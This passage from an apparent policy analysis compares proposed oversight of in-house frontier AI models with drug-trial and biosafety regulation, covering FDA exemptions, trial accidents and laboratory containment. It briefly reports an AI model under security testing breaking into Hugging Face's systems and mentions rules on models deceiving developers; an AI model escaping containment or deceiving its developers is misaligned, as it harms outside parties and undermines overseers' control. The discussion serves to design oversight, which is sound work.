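| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Named federal regulations | Account of benefits, risks and safeguards | Harmful incidents within 72 hours | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | Consumers could still sue for damages |

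The evidence on sandboxes from outside AI mostly concerns their effects on businesses. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and attracted more venture capital, along with a World Bank warning that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. Neither finding shows whether customers were safer.

### Why frontier models fit these schemes less well

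Nolla's system does one task, and a physician can judge whether it did it correctly. Patients know they are using an AI, and each case is much like the last. A regulator can therefore learn something from 500 cases.

A frontier model inside a company may write code and analyse experiments on the same day. Five hundred safe coding sessions are little evidence of what it will do when engineers connect it to a new tool, and by then the company may have replaced it with a later checkpoint. Flaws in its work are also harder to find, particularly in code that trains another model. Consent is not a safeguard either. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's security tests, so it could not withdraw from them.

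Conditional exemptions also work only if companies have a reason to apply for them. Nolla came forward because it needed Utah's permission to prescribe. A frontier developer can already use its own model in-house almost everywhere, so it gains nothing by applying. For internal frontier models, the middle position therefore requires new regulation first, imposing a duty that companies want to avoid.

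The nearest fit is a new sandbox that the European Union has allowed the AI Office to open for systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models. OpenAI or Anthropic could in principle apply, though small companies get priority. But this sandbox too covers only work before a system goes into service. If internal use counts as putting a system into service, the sandbox stops covering the model once staff start relying on it. The company has few duties for the sandbox to relieve if internal use doesn't count.

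Some of Utah's terms would still work well for frontier models. Utah does not move a company to lighter supervision merely because time has passed. For a frontier model, each stage could depend on what the model is allowed to access, starting with an isolated computer and extending to the company's network only after review. The exemption could also expire by default, as it does in Utah, so that a company with a model it never plans to release would have to keep justifying it.

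### Carpenter and Ezell on drug-style approval

A stricter alternative would be to treat frontier models like new medicines, which companies may test under conditions but not sell without approval. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined this idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a developer must run a minimum set of experiments and the government bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

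Approval requires a fixed product, such as a medicine at a set dose for a particular illness, but a model keeps changing. Regulators also need to know roughly which harms to test for, and with frontier AI they may be unable to list the harms, let alone estimate their likelihood. Some could spread well beyond the model's users, so a trial on volunteers would not contain or measure them. Finally, responsibility is scattered, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it.

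Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They think governments could learn from lighter forms of AI regulation, and that better testing methods might eventually solve some of these problems. This gives the middle position some support, since controlled experiments are one way for governments to learn.

Two think-tank reports offer answers to parts of this critique, although neither was written as a reply. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before Sale* (2023) argues that regulators can deal with a changing product by evaluating it repeatedly throughout its life, and that developers should have to prove it is safe. On this view, uncertainty about harm is a reason to require approval before sale. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasises that the FDA's power over market entry makes companies produce evidence that would not otherwise exist.

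The second answer is persuasive for models on their way to market, but not for those a company keeps in-house. Scattered responsibility, however, is less of a problem in-house, where one company trains, adapts and uses the model. A regulator could also avoid part of the difficulty over definition by approving a research site and its controls instead of every version of a model.

### The questions that divide the three positions

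A release rule requires officials to distinguish research from use only when outsiders gain access to a model, which is usually easy to see. People who want duties to start at first internal use think the distinction already no longer holds inside AI companies. A controlled exemption also needs a boundary, but the law could base it on what a model can access, which is easier to inspect than a company's purpose.

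The Hugging Face break-in showed that a system kept inside a company can harm outsiders. People still disagree about how often this will happen, how bad it could get, and whether better isolation during tests would have been enough to prevent the break-in.

The middle position depends more than the other two on whether conditions hold in practice. A limit on network access is useless if nobody enforces it, and an end date has little effect if officials always renew the exemption. People who would leave research unregulated expect the conditions to grow into a licensing requirement, while those who want duties to apply earlier expect companies to treat the conditions as a formality.

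**Are the conditions worth the delay?** Conditions can delay useful work, including safety experiments. They might also prevent a rare but very large accident, though nobody can estimate that chance well. We have about two years of evidence from AI sandboxes, and decades from medicine, on how much conditions delay work and whether they hold.

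## How medicine controls experimental drugs and devices, and how well it has worked

American drug law has had a conditional exemption for research for more than sixty years. A company normally may not ship a new drug until the FDA approves it for sale. An investigational new drug application, or IND, lifts that ban so the company can test the drug on people. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the government's online copy of the rules, still gives an older name for the IND, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug."

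### One drug through the American rules

Even the laboratory exemption has conditions, though they are light. A company with a pill that lowers blood pressure in rats, for example, may send it to other laboratories for tests in animals or test tubes without filing an IND. But it must label the pill as not for human use, check that the recipients do such work, and keep records of each shipment for two years. The FDA can inspect those records, and it can withdraw permission to ship if the work is unsafe or isn't genuine science.

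The full rules apply from the first human subject onward. Before then, the company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) that explains how it makes the drug, what the drug did to animals and how each planned study will work. It must also outline its plans for the coming year and estimate how many people will take the drug. The FDA asks for less detail about a first trial, which usually has 20 to 80 participants, than about later trials with hundreds or thousands. The agency doesn't expect a final specification for the drug until the end of the process, because it assumes the product will change.

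The company then waits 30 days, and the exemption takes effect unless the FDA objects in that time. Real-world tests under the AI Act are similarly considered approved if the regulator doesn't respond.

An institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, must also approve the study. The doctors running the study must obtain each participant's informed consent, with narrow exceptions such as some emergency research. If the company wants to raise the dose above the planned level, it must first send the FDA an amended protocol and get the board's approval. It can make a change immediately if the change is needed to remove an immediate danger, but must report the change afterwards.

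The FDA can stop a trial at any time with an order called a clinical hold, by telephone if necessary. It may do so because participants face an unreasonable risk or because the company has provided too little information to judge the risk. No new participants may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. It also has 30 days to answer a company that has dealt with all of its concerns. If it misses that deadline, the hold stays in place, whereas a new trial can start if the FDA doesn't respond in time.

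If a participant unexpectedly dies or nearly dies and the company suspects the drug, it must tell the FDA within seven days of learning of it. It has 15 days to report other serious, unexpected reactions that it suspects the drug caused. The 15-day rule also covers laboratory and animal findings that suggest a significant risk to people, so a company may have to report a danger before anyone is hurt. The company must also warn every doctor who is testing the drug.

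The starting point for the 15 days should be clearer. The regulation counts them from when the company decides that an event qualifies for a report, but *IND Application Reporting*, FDA's plain-language guide, counts them from when the company first receives the information. Under the regulation, a company could gain time by deciding slowly, although it must review safety information promptly. The regulation also states that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason not to report.

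Each year, the company sends the FDA a list of participants who died or dropped out because of side effects, a summary of its new findings and a plan for the next year. The exemption has no fixed end date. If nobody joins a trial for two years, the FDA may declare the IND inactive, and it may terminate the IND after five years of inactivity. To revive an inactive IND, the company must file a new plan and wait up to another 30 days.

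The FDA can also terminate an active IND, for instance if the company made false statements or failed to report. The company usually gets 30 days to respond, but the FDA must act at once if it finds an immediate and substantial danger to people's health.

### Devices and the European rules

The device rules, in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), vary more with risk. A company testing a "significant risk" device, such as an implant that could seriously injure a patient, needs permission from both the FDA and a review board. Most other devices need only the board's approval, so the FDA may never receive an application. The company has to explain to the board why the risk is not significant, and the board can overrule the company. If it does, the company must tell the FDA within five working days and cannot begin testing without the FDA's permission.

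Some studies need no application. One exemption covers a non-invasive diagnostic device if doctors confirm each diagnosis by an established method. Because this exemption depends on whether anyone relies on the device's result, it may be clearer than European law about how to treat a hospital AI system running in "silent mode".

Companies often redesign a device during a trial. A company needs approval before making a significant change to the design. It can make a smaller change in response to the trial's findings without advance approval, but must notify the FDA within five working days. It can report minor changes to the study's paperwork in its annual report. If a device causes serious harm that the company did not anticipate, the company must report its evaluation of the harm to the FDA within 10 working days.

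A company may not promote or test-market an investigational device. It may charge for one, but only enough to recover the costs of research, development, manufacture and handling. Drug companies need the FDA's permission to charge for an investigational drug and can generally recover only the direct costs of supplying it. These limits stop a company from running a business and calling it research. Companies also may not unduly prolong a drug trial once they appear to have enough data to apply for approval.

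In January 2022, the European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation began to replace the Clinical Trials Directive, which had been heavily criticised for the burden it put on academic researchers. A company now files one application for all the countries where it wants to run a trial. One country leads the scientific assessment, and each country does its own ethical review. Low-risk trials get lighter rules, as the Commission had proposed. The deadlines for reporting serious unexpected reactions are also seven and 15 days. Authorisation lapses in any country where nobody has joined the trial within two years, unless that country agrees to extend it. This is closer to a true sunset clause than the American rule, which requires an official to act.

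### Expanded access and Right to Try

Some patients are too ill to wait for approval and can't join a trial. Under the FDA's expanded access rules, they can take an experimental drug as treatment if they have a serious disease and no satisfactory alternative. The FDA must find that the possible benefit justifies the risk and that the treatment will not interfere with the trials needed for approval. The treatment also needs ethical review and informed consent, and the drug company or treating doctor must report serious side effects.

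The FDA requires more evidence when more patients will receive an experimental drug. For one person, the doctor must judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease. Wide use for a serious disease ordinarily requires data from late-stage trials, although the FDA accepts less if patients are likely to die within months. In an emergency, an FDA official can give permission by telephone, and the paperwork is due within 15 working days.

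Critics argued that even this was too slow for dying patients, and Congress passed the Right to Try Act in 2018. It lets a patient with a life-threatening disease take a drug that has completed a phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people, without permission from the FDA or an ethics board. The patient must have exhausted the approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. The company must agree to supply it, and the patient must consent in writing. Companies send the FDA only a yearly summary of how many patients they treated and any serious harm they know of. The Act also shields them from most lawsuits.

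The FDA was probably not the main obstacle. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2017 that the FDA had allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 expanded access requests over four years. Companies can still refuse to supply a drug under either route, and few seem to have used Right to Try. The Act therefore removed two independent checks for a small gain in access. Those checks may still have been useful despite the 99% approval rate, because officials can ask for a safer dose before they agree, and doctors may not submit requests they expect to fail.

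### Laboratory tests and Theranos

The closest medical parallel to internal deployment is the laboratory-developed test, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The laboratory receives patients' samples and sends back results, but the test itself never leaves the building. The FDA long maintained that these tests were medical devices, but from 1976 it generally chose not to enforce the device rules against them. Laboratories still had to meet separate federal standards for staff and quality control, but they did not have to prove to the FDA that a new test worked before using it on patients.

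This arrangement made some sense in 1976, when a hospital laboratory might make a simple test for its own doctors. It also let specialists develop tests for rare diseases that no manufacturer would bother with. In February 2020, many American laboratories could not use their own coronavirus tests until the FDA authorised them under emergency rules, which probably slowed the country's response. But the arrangement also covered companies that sold complex tests nationwide.

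Theranos, a Californian start-up, began offering blood tests through pharmacies in 2013 and promised accurate results from a few drops of blood. It ran the tests in its own laboratories, so it could treat them as laboratory-developed and sell them without FDA review. By the time the company collapsed, the FDA had cleared only one of its tests, for a herpes virus. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own testing machines, after patients and doctors had relied on them. A jury later convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

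An FDA review before sale might well have exposed the machines' inaccuracy, since Theranos would have had to submit data on how well they worked. Non-enforcement was one reason the company got so far, but it also deceived its investors and partners, and it might have deceived the FDA as well. Officials stopped it with powers they already had. In 2015, FDA inspectors objected that the small tube Theranos used to collect blood was an uncleared device. The agency that oversees laboratories then inspected one of the company's sites, found serious deficiencies and revoked its certificate. Those inspections began about two years after the first pharmacy customers gave blood.

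In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end its exemption for laboratory-developed tests in stages over four years. The exemption had begun as an official's choice and had lasted almost fifty years. Laboratories sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. The judge held that the FDA had never had the power to regulate these tests, because the device law covers physical products and a laboratory-developed test is a service that professionals perform. The FDA formally withdrew the rule that September.

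| Route | Who must agree first | What the FDA learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug trial | The FDA, by silence if necessary, and a review board | Serious unexpected reactions within 7 or 15 days; annual reports |
| Trial of a significant-risk device | The FDA and a review board | Serious unanticipated harm within 10 working days; annual reports |
| Trial of most other devices | A review board | Serious unanticipated harm within 10 working days |
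| Expanded access | The FDA, the company and usually a review board | Much the same as in a drug trial |
| Right to Try | The patient, the doctor and the company | A yearly summary |
| Laboratory-developed test | Nobody outside the laboratory | Little, unless it investigates |

### How often early trials hurt people

Phase 1 trials should be the most dangerous stage, because researchers know least about the drug. Many of the participants are healthy people who join for money and can expect no medical benefit. The best-known study of what happens to them is a meta-analysis by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, which pooled 394 trials that the drug company Pfizer ran at its three dedicated phase 1 sites between 2004 and 2011. The trials did not include cancer drugs, which are often too toxic to give to healthy people.

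Penn Today, the university's news service, reported 34 serious adverse events among 11,028 participants, or 0.31%. The researchers attributed 11 of these events, about one per 1,000 participants, to the drugs and seven to study procedures such as taking samples. The other 16 had neither cause, and four of those happened to people on a placebo. The drugs caused no deaths or lasting disabilities. Almost two-thirds of participants had some adverse event, but these were mostly mild, with headaches and drowsiness the most common.

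Other studies found similar results. *Risks of phase I research with healthy participants* reviewed 475 trials published between 2008 and 2012, with 27,185 participants, and found a median of zero serious adverse events. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* counted 15 serious events among 3,194 participants at a British unit in Leeds between 2016 and 2021, or about 0.5%. Adverse events were less common there in the first trial of a drug in humans than in later ones, perhaps because researchers start with low doses. Even in trials of treatments for solid tumours, where patients are already very ill, the National Cancer Institute reported that the risk of death from the treatment had stayed below 1% over two decades.

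These figures are reassuring about ordinary trials but less informative about the worst ones. A median of zero means only that at least half the trials had no serious events, and it would stay at zero if one trial had killed everyone in it. Emanuel's study recorded no deaths among 11,028 participants, but the true death rate could be as high as about one in 3,700, by the rule of thumb that applies to Utah's prescribing pilots. The real uncertainty is wider, because those participants were only 4,620 different people, some of whom joined several trials. People who reacted badly to one trial may have been less likely to join another.

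Some harm may also go unrecorded. Researchers rely partly on volunteers to report their own symptoms, and a volunteer who reports one may have to leave the trial. Concern that this gives volunteers a financial reason to hide side effects led McManus and Fisher (2018) to interview 131 American volunteers for *To Report or Not to Report*. Volunteers are more likely to hide a headache than organ failure, so underreporting should affect the count of mild events most. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* adds that little is known about the cumulative risk to people who join one trial after another. The published review also leaves out trials that companies never published, and Pfizer's dedicated sites may be better run than most.

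None of these studies compares regulated trials with unregulated ones, so they can't show how much of the safety comes from the rules. Companies have their own reasons not to injure volunteers, including the risk of lawsuits and of losing a promising drug. We can learn more about the rules from the trials that went badly wrong, because investigators examined which controls had failed.

### Jesse Gelsinger, 1999

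Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with diet and medicine. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He died four days later from a severe immune reaction.

The FDA had allowed the trial, a federal advisory committee on gene research had reviewed it, and the university's review board had approved it. According to the FDA, the researchers then failed to report promptly that earlier participants had suffered liver reactions serious enough to pause the trial. They also treated Gelsinger although his blood ammonia was above the limit in the protocol. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar virus. The university disputed some of the findings and later settled with the government without admitting wrongdoing.

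Of these controls, reporting failed most clearly, and not only in Pennsylvania. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked for records from other trials using similar viruses, it received 691 reports of serious adverse events. Researchers had sent only 39 of them on time. In 2000, the FDA and the NIH began requiring gene therapy sponsors to submit plans for monitoring their trials, and the government set up a new office to protect research participants. Researchers already had a duty to report, so the reforms were mostly meant to check that they did.

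### TGN1412, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated the immune system, and its German developer hoped to use it against diseases such as leukaemia. Its first human trial began on 13 March 2006 at Northwick Park Hospital in London, according to the Royal Statistical Society (2007). Six healthy men received the drug within minutes of one another. All six had multiorgan failure (*Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*), but they survived.

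According to Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials*, Britain's medicines regulator later concluded that the reaction was an unpredictable side effect. The regulator had authorised the trial itself, so its conclusion deserves some caution. The company had chosen a starting dose 500 times lower than one that monkeys had tolerated, but the antibody acted much more strongly on human immune cells. Later estimates suggested that even this dose was enough for the antibody to reach most of its targets in the body.

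Even without hindsight, the researchers could have seen that the doses were too close together. If they had given the drug to one man and waited a day, five of the six would probably have escaped injury. The government asked a group of experts under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to review the rules. The group's interim report recommended this precaution for similar trials, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*.

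Applied Clinical Trials reported that Duff's group also wanted regulators to consult independent experts before approving high-risk trials, and companies to share information about unpublished trials and adverse reactions. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* describes information-sharing and cautious dosing as central to the final recommendations. In 2007, the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline for first trials in humans. For high-risk drugs, the agency told companies to base the starting dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect, and no longer only on what animals could tolerate.

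### BIA 10-2474, 2016

Ten years later, the Portuguese company Bial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug intended for pain and other conditions, at a private clinic in Rennes, France. The French regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. Earlier groups of volunteers had taken lower doses without serious harm. In January 2016, six men began taking 50 milligrams a day. One fell ill on the fifth day, went to hospital that evening and later died. The other five also went to hospital, some with brain injuries.

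The clinic gave the remaining five men another dose the next morning. French government inspectors found that the clinic had not properly checked the sick man's condition first and had not told the others about him, so they couldn't decide whether to continue. The company and the clinic informed the regulator only on 14 January, four days after he went to hospital. That would be within the seven-day limit for reporting life-threatening reactions, but the inspectors considered it too late, because a safety problem serious enough to stop a trial required immediate notice.

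The plan was also faulty. Experts working for the French regulator found that the dose was many times higher than needed for the drug's full effect, and that the last increase, from 20 to 50 milligrams, was too steep. The 2007 guideline had concentrated on the first dose, but this drug caused harm after several doses. In 2017, the European Medicines Agency revised the guideline to cover repeated doses, maximum doses and rules for when to stop.

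Regulators had authorised all three trials, so prior approval alone did not protect the participants. It might have worked better in London and Rennes if officials had questioned the doses more closely. But in Pennsylvania and Rennes, people running the trial had a warning but continued. Each accident led to more specific rules, and the Rennes accident exposed a gap in the rules written after London. Such accidents are still rare. More than 100,000 healthy people join non-cancer phase 1 trials each year, according to Penn Today.

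### What carries over to AI

The drug rules take effect when a drug is first given to a person, because a drug in a locked cabinet is harmless. A research-stage AI model with a network connection can hurt outsiders even if it has no enrolled subjects, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Regulating AI research only once it enrolls human subjects would therefore exempt most of the work that worries people. The nearest equivalent to the first human dose is probably when a model can first affect anything outside an isolated computer.

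Safety is also difficult to measure without subjects. Emanuel could calculate a rate by dividing 34 events by 11,028 participants. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many sessions the models ran or how closely anyone monitored them. A company could report incidents per thousand hours of use, but even a low rate would offer little reassurance, because a single AI incident could affect far more people than the six in a trial group.

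Medicine's seven-day reporting deadline is useful only because somebody usually discovers the harm quickly. Trial participants notice when they feel ill, and doctors test their blood. But if an AI model gets into an outside company's computers, the company may not notice for months, so for AI, monitoring matters more than the exact deadline.

Other controls transfer more easily because they do not depend on patients. A developer can start one copy of a new model and examine what it did before starting thousands, a precaution that would have spared most of the men in London. An official can order a hold. The device rules already separate changes that need approval from those that need only a notice, which would suit a model that engineers adjust every week. These rules also partly answer Carpenter and Ezell's objection that approval requires a fixed product. The FDA needs one to decide whether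 a drug can go on sale, but it lets companies test drugs and devices that are still changing.

The drug rule on laboratory findings is broader than California's and New York's rules on AI incidents, which mostly apply only when someone is injured or a model deceives its developer. But drug companies can decide whether a result is unexpected by checking it against a list of known side effects, and AI developers have no generally accepted equivalent. A similar rule for AI could therefore flood regulators with reports of odd but harmless behaviour.

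Of medicine's controls, those for ending an exemption would apply least well to AI. A drug company wants to finish its trials because limits on charging for experimental drugs keep its earnings low until the FDA approves the drug. An AI company can profit from a research-stage model without selling it, by using it to write code and build the next model. The FDA's rule on inactivity also would not end the exemption of a model in heavy use, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

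## How biosafety rules control laboratory research, and how well they have worked

Biosafety rules govern work with dangerous or genetically modified organisms. They apply to research itself, often before an experiment starts, because a virus, unlike an untested drug, can escape from the laboratory and harm people before any trial begins. They are therefore a closer precedent than drug law for AI models that a company uses only in-house.

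### The tiers of the NIH Guidelines

In 1974, biologists who had recently learned to combine DNA from different species voluntarily paused some experiments until they understood the hazards better. The NIH issued its first rules two years later. The current version, *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* (2024), sorts experiments into six tiers.

| Tier | Who must agree before work starts | Typical work |
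| --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt | Nobody | Kinds of work that the NIH has listed as low-risk |
| Notice | Nobody, but the researcher notifies the local biosafety committee on starting | Work suited to the lowest level of containment |
| Committee approval | The local committee | Most work that modifies disease-causing organisms |
| Human gene transfer | The local committee and any other authority with a say, such as the FDA | Giving modified genetic material to trial participants |
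| NIH staff approval | An NIH office and the local committee | Work with genes for extremely potent toxins |
| NIH director's approval | The director, after at least 15 days of public comment, and the local committee | Work that could make a disease harder to treat |

Researchers can run an exempt experiment without giving notice or getting committee approval. But the exemption doesn't apply to experiments in the three strictest tiers, so researchers can't use it to avoid national review.

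The Guidelines also set four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice at level 1 to the most secure laboratories at level 4. Researchers first consider how dangerous the organism is to a healthy adult, then adjust the level for what they plan to do with it. The Guidelines describe this as "ultimately a subjective process", which is one reason to have a committee check it. The committee needs at least five members, two of whom must represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. Members may not review their own projects, but all except the community representatives can be colleagues of the applicant, at an institution that would benefit from the grant.

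If the Guidelines do not explicitly cover a type of experiment, the committee may not let it begin until the NIH has decided what containment it needs. Familiar, low-risk work can go ahead without this wait. The NIH can also add to the exempt list after public consultation, and it has relaxed the rules considerably since 1976, as many of the hazards that biologists first feared did not appear. This is some evidence against the prediction that conditions on research only get stricter.

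Institutions have 30 days to report significant accidents and violations to the NIH. They must report some events immediately, including any potential exposure in a level 3 or level 4 laboratory. The NIH can't fine an institution for breaking the rules, but it can withdraw research money or require prior approval of every project there.

In August 2026, the NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines. The draft would cover natural pathogens as well as modified ones (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). According to an NIH comparison (2026), it would let one or a few committee members approve some lower-risk work on the committee's behalf. Institutions would need a written, NIH-approved assurance, valid for four years. They would also have to post every incident report on a public website, including reports of minor accidents that they would no longer send to the NIH. Currently, outsiders usually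 have to request reports under freedom of information law.

Whether the Guidelines and the draft are binding depends on funding. An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must follow the Guidelines in all such research, even in projects that someone else pays for. A company that takes none is only encouraged to comply. A similar rule for AI would not bind most frontier developers, because their money comes mainly from investors and customers.

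### Select agents

The American rules on select agents apply to private laboratories too, because they depend on what a laboratory holds. A select agent is a listed pathogen or toxin, such as anthrax or ricin, that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Congress ordered the current rules in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must normally register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run. The FBI checks each person who applies for access. Registrations and personal approvals last at most three years, and some experiments need separate permission.

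At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with approved access, according to its annual report. Officials carried out 196 inspections that year and barred 18 people from access. They did not suspend or revoke any registrations. One organisation entered a voluntary plan to correct serious problems, and officials referred 14 matters to the FBI. These figures could mean either that laboratories mostly obey the rules or that officials are reluctant to close them.

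The rules exclude some materials, such as certain weakened strains and small quantities of some toxins. A weakened strain loses its exclusion if a researcher restores its ability to cause disease.

There is also an exemption for diagnosis. A hospital laboratory may unexpectedly find a select agent in a patient's sample. eCFR's *Exemptions for overlap select agents and toxins*, which covers agents that threaten both people and animals, exempts the laboratory from registering if it destroys the agent or transfers it properly within seven days of identifying it. The laboratory must also report the finding, and must do so immediately for the most dangerous human pathogens, under the parallel rule reproduced by FindLaw. A laboratory that receives a select agent as a test of its accuracy has 90 days from receipt to report it, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Non FSAP Registered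 Facilities*.

The seven-day limit is a sunset clause, since it ends the exemption without any decision by an official. But the seven days start only when someone identifies the agent, so a laboratory could unknowingly keep one in its freezer for years.

### The European split between contained use and release

The European Union regulates modified organisms according to whether barriers separate them from the outside world. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the "contained use" of modified micro-organisms, for example in a sealed tank. Directive 2001/18/EC covers deliberate release, which means introducing a modified organism into the environment without specific containment measures, as in a field trial. Both apply to companies and universities, whoever funds the work. A separate directive on workplace safety covers natural pathogens.

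For contained use, the laboratory assesses the risk and puts the work into one of four classes. It must notify the national authority before it first uses a building for such work.

- **Class 1** (little or no risk): once the laboratory has notified the authority about the building, it can start further class 1 projects without telling anyone, but it must keep its risk assessments.
- **Class 2** (low risk): the laboratory notifies the authority of the work. It can start at once in a building already cleared for class 2 or above, and otherwise after 45 days if the authority does not object.
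- **Classes 3 and 4** (moderate and high risk): the laboratory needs written consent. The authority has 45 days to decide if it has already cleared the building for such work, and 90 days if not.

European biosafety law treats a regulator's failure to reply as permission only when the risk is low. The AI Act is more permissive, since even tests of high-risk systems on the public can count as approved if the regulator does not reply within 30 days.

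A researcher who has permission for contained work needs separate written consent for a field trial, and must submit a new risk assessment and a monitoring plan to get it. The authority should normally decide within 90 days. After the trial, the researcher must report the results. A company that wants to sell the organism needs another consent, which must be renewed after ten years at most. Laboratories must also tell the authority immediately about any accident in which a significant release could endanger health or the environment.

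Biosafety rules treat work as contained if it is behind a barrier that an official can inspect, whatever the work's purpose and whether or not anything is sold. By this test, an AI model with open internet access would be outside containment even before its release.

### Gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2026

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it is harmless, but a small part could make a pathogen more deadly or help it spread. Successive American governments have struggled to regulate that part without stopping the rest. The Obama administration paused such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and a framework for reviewing it followed in 2017 (Reason, 2025).

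A stricter policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which described the existing oversight as insufficient and suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the Biden policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials missed that deadline by almost a year.

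The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more harmful or transmissible, and recreating an extinct one. The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied partly on lists of organisms.

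A project that might produce one of these outcomes can still get federal money after several checks. The lead researcher must declare the risk in writing. A committee at the institution then helps prepare a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes. A single national review body makes a recommendation to the funding agency, ideally within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. If the work later appears to produce a banned outcome, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

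Researchers who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. This gives them a reason to stay alert, but it could also deter them from useful work close to the policy's limits. The review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is safe each year, which is a sensible way to catch wrong ones. Without these audits, officials would examine only projects whose researchers had reported a possible problem.

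The policy has two large gaps. First, its ban applies only to federal funding, and stopping all such research would need new legislation, according to the policy. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report their privately funded projects in this field once a year, but institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent checks. Second, the policy generally does not prohibit purely computational work. A researcher with a federal grant could use AI to design a dangerous organism, and the ban would apply only when a proposal included plans to make it.

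Scientists have criticised the policy's vagueness. Huxiu's *Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight. Lipsitch thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease.

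There is already some evidence of harm to research. According to Huxiu, officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new review. Guidance for institutions was due in November 2026, and agencies have until January 2027 to finish their own rules. Any official delay therefore holds up researchers, whereas the AI Act's 30-day rule lets them proceed if officials don't respond in time. To limit such delays, temporary bans need an end date, just as temporary exemptions do.

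### What the accident counts include

The main recent count of laboratory accidents comes from Stuart Blacksell and colleagues, who in 2023 reviewed journal articles and media reports from 2000 to 2021. They found that 309 people had caught infections in laboratories, involving 51 pathogens, and that eight of these people had died. They also found 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories. Three-quarters of the escapes involved pathogens from the second-highest risk group, which can cause serious disease but may be treatable. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a later review that summarises the work, attributes 69.3% of incidents to procedural errors by staff.

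Half of the 309 people had caught one common type of salmonella, and most of those cases came from American outbreaks linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. The total is therefore less informative about dangerous research than it first appears. It is a safety failure when a student takes salmonella home, but a different one from the escape of a virus that could start an epidemic.

American select agent reports cover the more dangerous organisms. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release, and a "release" includes exposing a worker, even if nothing leaves the building. From 2004 to 2010 the CDC received 639 release reports, or about 91 a year, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Only 11 involved an infection, nobody died, and no infected worker passed the disease on. According to the programme's 2024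 report, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no reported illness among the public since 2003.

This is a good record, and the large number of reports without infections suggests that laboratories report near misses. But it can't show how much of the safety comes from the rules, because infections may have been falling anyway. In 1976, the microbiologist Robert Pike published an analysis of 3,921 laboratory infections from roughly the previous half-century, far more per year than Blacksell and colleagues found. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* credits the decline in reports to better vaccines as well as better safeguards. Part of the difference also comes from counting methods, because Pike used surveys that picked up unpublished cases.

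### Accidents inside regulated laboratories

The best-known accidents of this century happened in laboratories that officials already oversaw. In spring 2004, two researchers at a government virus institute in Beijing caught SARS, whose worldwide outbreak had ended the previous summer. Seven other people then fell ill, and the mother of one researcher died. Chinese investigators found that staff had taken live virus into an ordinary laboratory, believing it was dead, and that the institute had not properly checked. The institute was also slow to recognise that its staff were infected. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that four workers there were infected in all.

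A similar mistake happened in June 2014 at the CDC, which helped to enforce the select agent rules. Staff in one of its high-containment laboratories sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less secure laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though none became ill. The CDC's own review found that senior staff had not approved a written plan for the work, which is a basic precaution.

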